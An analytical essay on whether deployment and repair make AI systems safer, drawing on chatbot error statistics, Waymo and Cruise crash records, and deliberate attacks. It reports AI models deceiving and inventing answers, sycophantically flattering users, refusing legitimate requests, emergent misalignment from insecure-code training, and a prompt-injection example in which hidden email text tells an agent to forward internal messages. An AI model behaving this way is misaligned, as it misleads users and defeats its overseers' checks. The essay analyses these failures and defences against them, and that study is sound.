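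A pharmacy chatbot might tell a customer on warfarin, a blood thinner, that it's safe to add ibuprofen. The combination can cause serious bleeding.

The developer could train the model further on corrected answers. This might also teach it to warn about naproxen, a similar painkiller, or to answer correctly in Spanish. But the model might learn only the wording of the examples, or start warning everyone off ibuprofen. The examples alone don't determine which lesson it learns, as Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes, and about 20% of the time it then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers to a set of questions unrelated to code. When the examples said that the insecure code was for a security class, the effect didn't appear. Training meant to improve a model can also change its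 behavior too broadly, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

A filter is a separate program that blocks certain questions or answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the only new harm it can do is block something useful. A filter that blocks any answer naming both warfarin and ibuprofen would miss answers that use brand names, and would block correct warnings against combining the two drugs. A filter that classifies answers by meaning would do better, but it can still block many more good answers than bad ones. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it blocks about 53 good answers for every dangerous one it catches.

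The pharmacy could instead change the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, for example by telling it to refer questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist. This change takes minutes to make and is easy to reverse. But the model may not follow the instruction every time, and it might also refer harmless questions, such as ones about toothpaste. A few lines of instructions can also have much larger effects. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and the company blamed a change that had brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

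Finally, the pharmacy could remove a tool or a capability. If the chatbot has no access to the ordering system, it can't order the ibuprofen, however bad its advice. None of the other repairs guarantees this as firmly, but the chatbot can no longer place correct orders either. If it refused all questions about drug combinations, it would not give this bad answer, but it would also give none of the good warnings, and some customers would then take the pills without asking anyone.

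Removing knowledge from the model itself is harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data they used to train models. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the information if someone supplied it in the conversation. The method also requires training a model from scratch, so it improves the next model but doesn't repair the one already in use.

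### Regressions between model versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known early measurements of model regressions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, since half the test numbers were prime. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. This change could break software that expected only code, even though the code itself wasn't necessarily worse.

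On a set of visual puzzles, the June version did slightly better overall but failed some that the March version had solved. A higher average can include many such reversals. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the new model may have corrected 5% of the answers and got no new ones wrong, or corrected 15% and got another 10% wrong. Someone who relies on the answers that are now wrong is worse off, even though the overall failure rate has fallen.

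More capable models can regress too. *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 answered 59% of questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, compared with 47% for the older o1, but its rate of made-up answers rose from 16% to 33%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. Whether the change counts as progress depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer.

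Some regressions come from ordinary code around the model, and developers can repair those like any other bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that runs Claude. One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server, including 16% of them in the worst hour. Users reported a decline in quality that Anthropic's own evaluations had missed, and engineers could correct the routing without retraining the model.

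### What survives when a developer replaces the model

Most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same throughout Ozment and Schechter's study, so old repairs remained in place while people kept searching the surrounding code for flaws. A developer who trains a new model from scratch keeps none of the old weights. Updating an existing model keeps more of them, but further training can still weaken earlier repairs.

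The developer can keep what it needs to make the repair again. The pharmacy's corrected answers can go into the next model's training data, and the question about warfarin can become a test that every new version must pass before release. Suppose repairs cut a model's failure rate from 100 to 20 per million conversations, and its replacement would start at 100 without the saved tests and data. If these preserve three-quarters of the improvement, the replacement starts at 40, which is lower than the old model's rate at release but twice its rate after the repairs.

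Filters, limits on tools and the software that runs the model can stay in place when the developer replaces the model, and they can become more reliable over time, much as old code does. They may still need adjusting. A filter tuned to one model's phrasing may miss the same mistake when another model words it differently, and an instruction that corrected the old model's overconfidence could make a more cautious successor too hesitant to be useful.

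A perfect score on the saved tests doesn't establish a low failure rate. Miller's calculation requires a random sample of real use, and these tests were collected from past failures. If the developer has also trained the new model on those questions, it may pass every test and still give the wrong answer about naproxen.

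## Errors that ordinary chatbot users can see

Everyday chatbot mistakes include false statements, needless refusals and poor replies to people in distress. If deploying AI systems and fixing their errors can make any kind of failure rarer, these mistakes should be the easiest to reduce, because they are common, users notice many of them, and nobody is trying to cause them.

OpenAI publishes evidence on all of these in the system cards for its models. Most of it comes from fixed tests, in which each model answers the same prompts. A few figures come from live traffic, a sample of real conversations. Fixed tests make models easier to compare, but OpenAI deliberately fills many of them with hard cases, so their failure rates are much higher than those in ordinary use.

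### False statements

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a second model with web access to grade answers for factual errors, on prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that GPT-5's fast version made at least one major error in 11.6% of answers, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the share fell from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for GPT-5. Human checkers agreed with the grading model about 75% of the time, though OpenAI thought the model was better at spotting errors than they were.

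The rate hasn't fallen with every release. For the reasoning versions, Aigazine's report on the GPT-5.2 card gave 7.3% for GPT-5, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had reported 4.8% for GPT-5 four months earlier, so the test or the model must have changed. The 2.5-point gap between the two GPT-5 figures is larger than the 1.5-point improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, so figures from different cards can't safely be joined into one curve.

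In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI also reports tests on old conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that each claim was 23% more likely to be correct than with GPT-5.4, but that answers contained an error only 3% less often, because they contained more claims. For example, if 4% of claims are wrong, independently of each other, about 34% of ten-claim answers contain an error. If only 3% of claims are wrong but answers grow to 13 claims, about 33% of answers still contain an error.

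Errors fell more in the faster models that handle most ChatGPT use. On flagged conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant, according to Peters in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If the test stayed the same, those two steps removed about three-quarters of the errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported another substantial fall in September, and Astra was also less likely to repeat errors users had flagged. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

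The average failure rate can fall while one kind of failure becomes more common. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes monitors that checked the models' reasoning in a sample of live trial traffic for deception, such as invented facts or false claims to have done some work. The rate of deception fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1's reasoning version to 1.6% for GPT-5.2's. But when OpenAI asked about a missing image and demanded an answer in a strict format, such as a single integer, the share of invented answers rose from 34% to 89%.

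Independent tests are scarcer. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, according to the newsletter writer karozieminski. That was a record at the time. When it didn't answer correctly, it guessed 86% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know, so it was wrong on about 37% of all the questions and declined to answer only 6%. Anthropic's figures show a smaller improvement on a related problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises in questions 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made that test harder, so its earlier results aren't comparable.

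### Why models keep guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to how developers train and score models. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training can be expected to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

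Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 10% sure of a date gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues wanted to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

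Users can correct individual factual errors, such as a wrong birthday, but the supply of such errors is practically endless. Training a model to decline when it is unsure addresses the whole class, and OpenAI has shown that this can work. On SimpleQA, a fixed test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, GPT-5's small reasoning model, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. A developer could make that improvement with a better scoring rule, without feedback from users.

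### Needless refusals

Users can easily see when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. Developers can easily make it refuse less, but doing so without producing more unsafe answers is difficult, so a refusal rate means little without the rate of unsafe answers.

OpenAI used to train its models either to help fully or to refuse outright. With GPT-5, it began training them to give as much help as they safely could, for example by explaining a risky subject in general terms without giving working instructions. It reported that this made answers safer and more helpful. The Astra card reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the size of the trend is unclear because OpenAI's cards give long series of scores for unsafe answers but mostly describe needless refusals in words or charts.

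Some changes have probably made chatbots refuse more legitimate requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and OpenAI acknowledged that such measures can hinder legitimate users. Faulty grading can have the same effect. GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on hateful content, but OpenAI found that the grader had penalised the model for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows. Training the model to raise that score would have taught it to refuse legitimate translations.

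### Replies to people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a new version of ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), staff used real conversations, tests and user research to find where problems arose. They wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had outside mental health experts review them, and used them to train the model and grade its answers. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' replies.

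OpenAI reported the results in three ways.

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | Undesired replies on a hard fixed test | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 73% before, 8% after | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% before, 9% after | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 50% before, 3% after | 42% |

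All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. These replies are also hard to judge. Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of them. Two people guessing at random would agree on 50% if half the replies were bad.

The fixed tests probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model would fail 100% of the time and the second about 10%, even though they are equally good.

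Live traffic avoids this problem but is hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so even an accurate detector could raise more false alarms than correct ones, as with the pharmacy chatbot's filter. OpenAI also reported how much failures fell but not how often replies still went wrong, and it measured whether replies followed its guides, not whether they left people better off.

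The failure rate didn't fall with every release. On the fixed mental health test, the default model's failure rate was 75% in August 2025, 6% in October, 12% for GPT-5.1 in November and 0.5% for GPT-5.2 in December. In live trials, though, GPT-5.1 seemed slightly better than the October version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The live evidence was weak, because a trial with a million messages would include only about a hundred of the relevant kind.

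As scores on the old tests approached 100%, OpenAI added harder ones in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. On the self-harm version, 18.4% of GPT-5.3 Instant's replies broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.5 Instant at its release. Two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant cut the rate to 14.8% in May 2026 and 3.3% in June. Then OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rate tripled to 9.9%. This was still below the 16.1% at GPT-5.5 Instant's release, so some of the improvement had carried over. OpenAI saw no such rise in live trials and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Astra did better than Sol on the same test in September.

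### Deployment or a better model?

GPT-4's gain in accuracy could have come from user feedback or from a more capable model. Most of the later figures on false statements don't separate these two causes either.

The October 2025 update allows a fairer comparison because OpenAI tested two versions of the same default model, released seven weeks apart. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the mental health score rose from 27% to 93%. The newer version did slightly worse on SimpleQA, with correct answers falling from 46% to 44% and wrong ones rising from 49% to 52%. A general gain in ability would probably have improved both scores, which suggests that the mental health gain came mostly from targeted fixes.

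Some of the improvement in live traffic may have come from changes outside the model. In September, OpenAI had begun testing a system that sends sensitive messages to models better suited to them, according to its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Fixing a specific failure doesn't always require deployment, because clinicians can invent difficult conversations and write good replies to them. To measure what real use added, OpenAI could train two copies of one model on the same number of examples, one copy on users' conversations and the other on examples written by experts who had never seen any such conversations. It could then randomly assign users to the two copies and have clinicians grade a random sample of replies without knowing which copy produced them.

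Repeating the experiment with a more capable model would separate the effect of capability from that of user data. Suppose the old model makes errors in 10% of answers without user data and 7% with it, while the new model makes errors in 5% and 4%. A developer that first used such data with the new model could report a fall from 10% to 4%. But user data would account for only one of those six points, because the new model already avoided most of the errors that users would have reported.

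OpenAI already has a way to make part of this comparison with fewer resources. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes taking past conversations, having a new model write its own version of the last reply, and labelling the results automatically. This keeps the users' messages the same for every model, but it can't show how people would have responded to the new replies.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

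On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In the last stage of training, a set of reward signals scores a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

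The update did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had only their impressions as grounds for delay. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

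The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

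Public deployment exposed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update within days, after private testing had missed it, and OpenAI fixed it quickly. But feedback from earlier deployment had helped cause the problem, and a small deployment had then made the update look like an improvement. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion, because more ratings reduce random error but can't remove a bias towards agreeable replies. OpenAI later admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

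OpenAI made more lasting progress once it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version. In early live trials, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

### When approval is a poor guide to harm

A thumbs-down is good evidence of harm when the user can recognise the failure and dislikes it. Users can tell that an answer was wrong when its code crashes or when the chatbot refuses a harmless question. But a person who believes that strangers are stealing their thoughts may prefer a reply that agrees, and a patient with no reason to doubt a false medical claim may thank the chatbot for it.

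User approval can also fail to reflect a safety measure's benefits. OpenAI developed short safety summaries that help ChatGPT notice signs of danger spread over several conversations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries didn't make everyday replies worse, but OpenAI couldn't have learned from ordinary users' ratings whether the summaries protected anyone.

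Even where users object to errors, their reports become less informative as the model improves. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people learn to trust them. Suppose the number of errors per 100 answers falls from ten to five, while the share that users report falls from 40% to 20% because they check less often. Reports then fall from four to one, a 75% drop, although errors fell by only 50%. To estimate the true error rate, someone has to check a random sample of all answers, including those nobody complained about.

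## Self-driving cars as a measured case

Self-driving car crash rates can be calculated without relying on users' complaints, because operators count the miles driven and US rules require them to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By June 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Patel based his argument partly on aeroplane crashes per mile, and Waymo's crashes per mile are the closest equivalent for an AI system.

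### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The intervals below come from applying Waymo's statistical method to the crash counts, and they reflect only chance variation in those counts.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
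| Any reported injury | about 182 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 79 | 0.29 (0.23–0.36) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |

These differences are very large, but they depend on how Waymo chose the human figures. Self-driving companies have to report even minor scrapes, while most human crash data come from police reports. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimates that only 22% of 736 reported self-driving crashes were serious enough that a person would probably have had to tell the police. Counting only those crashes, it finds that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. That is a smaller difference than Waymo reports for injuries, but it includes milder crashes and comes from outside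 the company.

NHTSA estimates that people also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, where it either knows of no good estimate of underreporting or uses police records unchanged.

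The human injury rate also depends heavily on the roads. It is 6.71 per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It excludes motorways from the comparison because it has driven few miles on them.

The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, but the age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models.

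Waymo's advantage varies with the kind of crash. At the human rate, its cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Its cars had 88 of these instead of 169. All these totals include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

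### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to go. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the probability of driving n miles without a death is exp(−1.09n/100,000,000). As in Miller's calculation for a run of successful tests, this has to fall to 5% for 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no worse, so

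n = −ln(0.05) × 100,000,000/1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

If one person dies during those miles, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo has almost reached the lower figure, but only by combining miles from many versions of its software. The national death rate also covers motorways and country roads, so it would be a poor benchmark for city driving.

Showing that a fleet is slightly better than people takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. Chance alone would often move the fleet's total by six or seven, so a gap of about 11 is only just large enough to detect.

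Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles in RAND's data, so a fleet could show that its injury rate is no worse than average by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. This is why Waymo can say much more about injuries than about deaths.

### Safer than people, or getting safer?

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers can't show whether deployment and the fixes that follow are making the cars safer. A fleet that was 82% safer than human drivers on its first day and never improved would give the same result, but its safety would come from design and testing before release. To find out whether the cars are improving, we need Waymo's crash rates at different times or for different software versions.

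Waymo doesn't publish crash rates by software version because, it says, splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to compare. Detecting a 20% fall in injury crashes between two periods would take about 260 million miles in each, more than a year's driving at Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week. But Waymo released new software in August 2025 and again that November.

Waymo's published totals allow a rough comparison over time. Through December 2025, it had 48 airbag crashes in 170.7 million miles, or 0.28 per million. Over the next six months, it had 31 more in 100.6 million miles, or 0.31 per million. The difference is well within what chance could produce. Leaving out Atlanta, which Waymo added to the data between the two totals, barely changes the difference.

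An earlier figure is harder to interpret. Waymo explains its statistics with an example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. If that was the true total at the time, the rate fell to 0.14 over the next 100 million miles and then doubled in 2026. Chance would rarely produce swings that large. Waymo may have changed how it counts these crashes, or the cars may have improved a lot and then become somewhat worse.

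The injury data show no recent trend either. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its cumulative totals to December 2025. The figure was still 82% in EVwire's account of the March 2026 data and in the June data. Cumulative totals change slowly, but a 90% reduction in the first half of 2026 would have raised the figure to 85%.

For serious injuries, the reduction grew from 92% in December to 95% in June. At the current human rate, both figures correspond to about three crashes, so there were apparently none in the most recent 100 million miles. That is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, since there was about a 17% chance of seeing none even if the crash rate hadn't changed. The recent count may also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

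Earlier data doesn't help much. In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million miles without a driver. The rate is now 0.67, but this doesn't establish a deterioration because the early rate represents about three crashes, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.2. A later peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In the latest data, the corresponding reductions in injury crashes are 96% and 93%.

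Waymo's expansion could be hiding some improvement. Its injury rate is lower in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) than in Los Angeles (0.86), and Phoenix's share of the driving fell from 37% of all miles before March 2026 to 23% of the miles driven between March and June. If each city's rate had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall rate by about 4%, which is too little to hide a large improvement.

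The comparison leaves out the places where Waymo has the least experience, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Waymo operates in 11 US cities, according to the industry group NetChoice, but the comparison covers five areas. If its cars crash more often in a new city or on motorways, the published rates won't show it yet.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a company can deploy an AI driver that is much safer than people, but weak evidence that the driver is still getting safer through use. Waymo may well have fixed hundreds of flaws, but the effect of those fixes is hard to see when crashes are already rare and many of them involve someone else's mistake.

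### The school bus failure

Individual failures can show more clearly what happens after a fix. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained the cause in its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a rule to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars as blocking the bus and moved them on. This regression came from the old rule interacting with the new prediction method.

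Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, a few days after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped school buses more often and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists media reports as the reason for the investigation. The crash reporting rules couldn't have alerted the regulator, because no car had hit anything.

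Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. On 5 November it also wrote to the Austin Independent School District in Texas to say that updates were in place. The district replied that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and that five of them had happened after Waymo's letter. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later violations. The district's count reached 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

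At least one of the later cases had a different cause and could have happened even if Waymo had fully repaired the August regression. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

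There may also have been an older cause. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, a period that began more than three months before the release Waymo blamed. We can't tell from the total whether any of the nine came before that release.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 cars to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

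Both statements can be true, and the fix could still have helped. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 60 in the next 35 weeks of school. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly number would have fallen by about 60%. The public can't do this calculation with real numbers because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered. Waymo's eight months without a citation include the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the car and pursuing the case.

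The November fix didn't end the problem. Later changes may have come much closer to ending it, if Waymo's statement about citations is complete. More than one flaw caused the same visible failure, so removing the first could lower the failure rate but not bring it to zero.

Waymo's software could let a car slow down but still drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Like removing the pharmacy chatbot's access to the ordering system, limiting where the cars go works without making the software any better at recognising a flood.

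### How Cruise lost the chance to learn

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, was also running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

This was the kind of rare event that deployment is supposed to reveal. The car's rule for what to do after a collision was dangerous when someone was trapped underneath. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the rule in their software.

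California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. Its first written reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and California's regulators said the company had withheld that part of the video from them. Cruise maintained that it had shown them all of it. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and that December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

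Cruise took weeks to turn the technical lesson from one crash into a repair, but it never returned to driverless service on a large scale, so the repair had little chance to prevent anything. Other companies could learn from the crash only because the missing details eventually came out. The reporting half of premise 3 failed here because Cruise had strong reasons to play down the flaw. Hiding it became worse for the company than reporting it only because regulators had the power to stop its cars.

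By contrast, Waymo told NHTSA about a January 2026 crash the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA. One of its cars had hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

### Why driving is easier to measure than conversation

A crash usually leaves damage that someone outside the company can see, and the law specifies who must report it, while a false answer from a chatbot may leave no trace outside the conversation. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage data. The IIHS researchers identified 50 Cruise crashes that were probably serious enough for a police report, but couldn't calculate a rate because they had mileage only for Waymo.

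The task also stays much the same. Waymo's cars do a job that people already do on the same streets, so human drivers provide a benchmark, and an injury crash in 2026 is roughly comparable to one in 2023. Each new chatbot, by contrast, can do things its predecessor couldn't, so its users ask for different things and it can fail in different ways. Waymo can also keep its cars off motorways until they are ready, but a developer can't restrict a chatbot's use in the same way.

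Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them within days, and chatbot developers have the same advantage. But they mostly lack an outside count of serious failures and a stable task on which to measure those failures. Without these, a developer could repair its system as diligently as Waymo does and still be unable to show that the repairs worked.

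## Deliberate attacks on deployed models

Unlike the pedestrians around a Waymo car, some users of language models study the software for weaknesses, and when a developer fixes one, they look for another.

Attackers use two main methods. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. This matters most for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and hidden text in one email tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill,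 2026) reported that criminals are already developing tools for prompt injection.

### Why an attack differs from an accident

An attacker chooses the input, so a flaw's rarity in ordinary use offers little protection. After a fix, the attacker can keep changing the input until something works again. As in Anderson's example, the attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed.

Developers can't list all the dangerous inputs. Language models read text in small chunks called tokens. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible inputs of just 50 tokens. A vast number of successful inputs may exploit the same weakness, so the number of weaknesses could still be limited. But a model has no faulty line of code to check, so when an attack stops working, it's hard to tell whether the developer has removed the weakness or only taught the model to recognise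 some examples of it.

### One success in many tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a developer cuts p from 10% to 1%. An attacker who tries once is then a tenth as likely to succeed, but one who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of at least one success, down from more than 99.9%. To bring that chance below 5%, the developer would have to cut p to about one in 2,000.

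These figures apply if a failed try has no consequences for the attacker. The last column of the table shows the case where the attacker can try forever, but each failure carries a 10% chance that the developer notices and bans the account.

| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | Unlimited tries, with a risk of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 53% |
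| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 1.0% |

With bans, cutting the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1% lowers the attacker's overall chance from 53% to about 9%, so detection restores much of the improvement's value. But an attacker with ten accounts still has a 62% chance. Bans are therefore only as effective as the developer's ability to stop people from returning under another name.

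Limiting an attacker to ten tries a day spreads 100 tries over ten days, which gives the developer time to notice them and change the defence. The limit alone doesn't change the attacker's odds over those 100 tries. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic's own rules require it to keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. These records could help Anthropic connect tries spread over several weeks.

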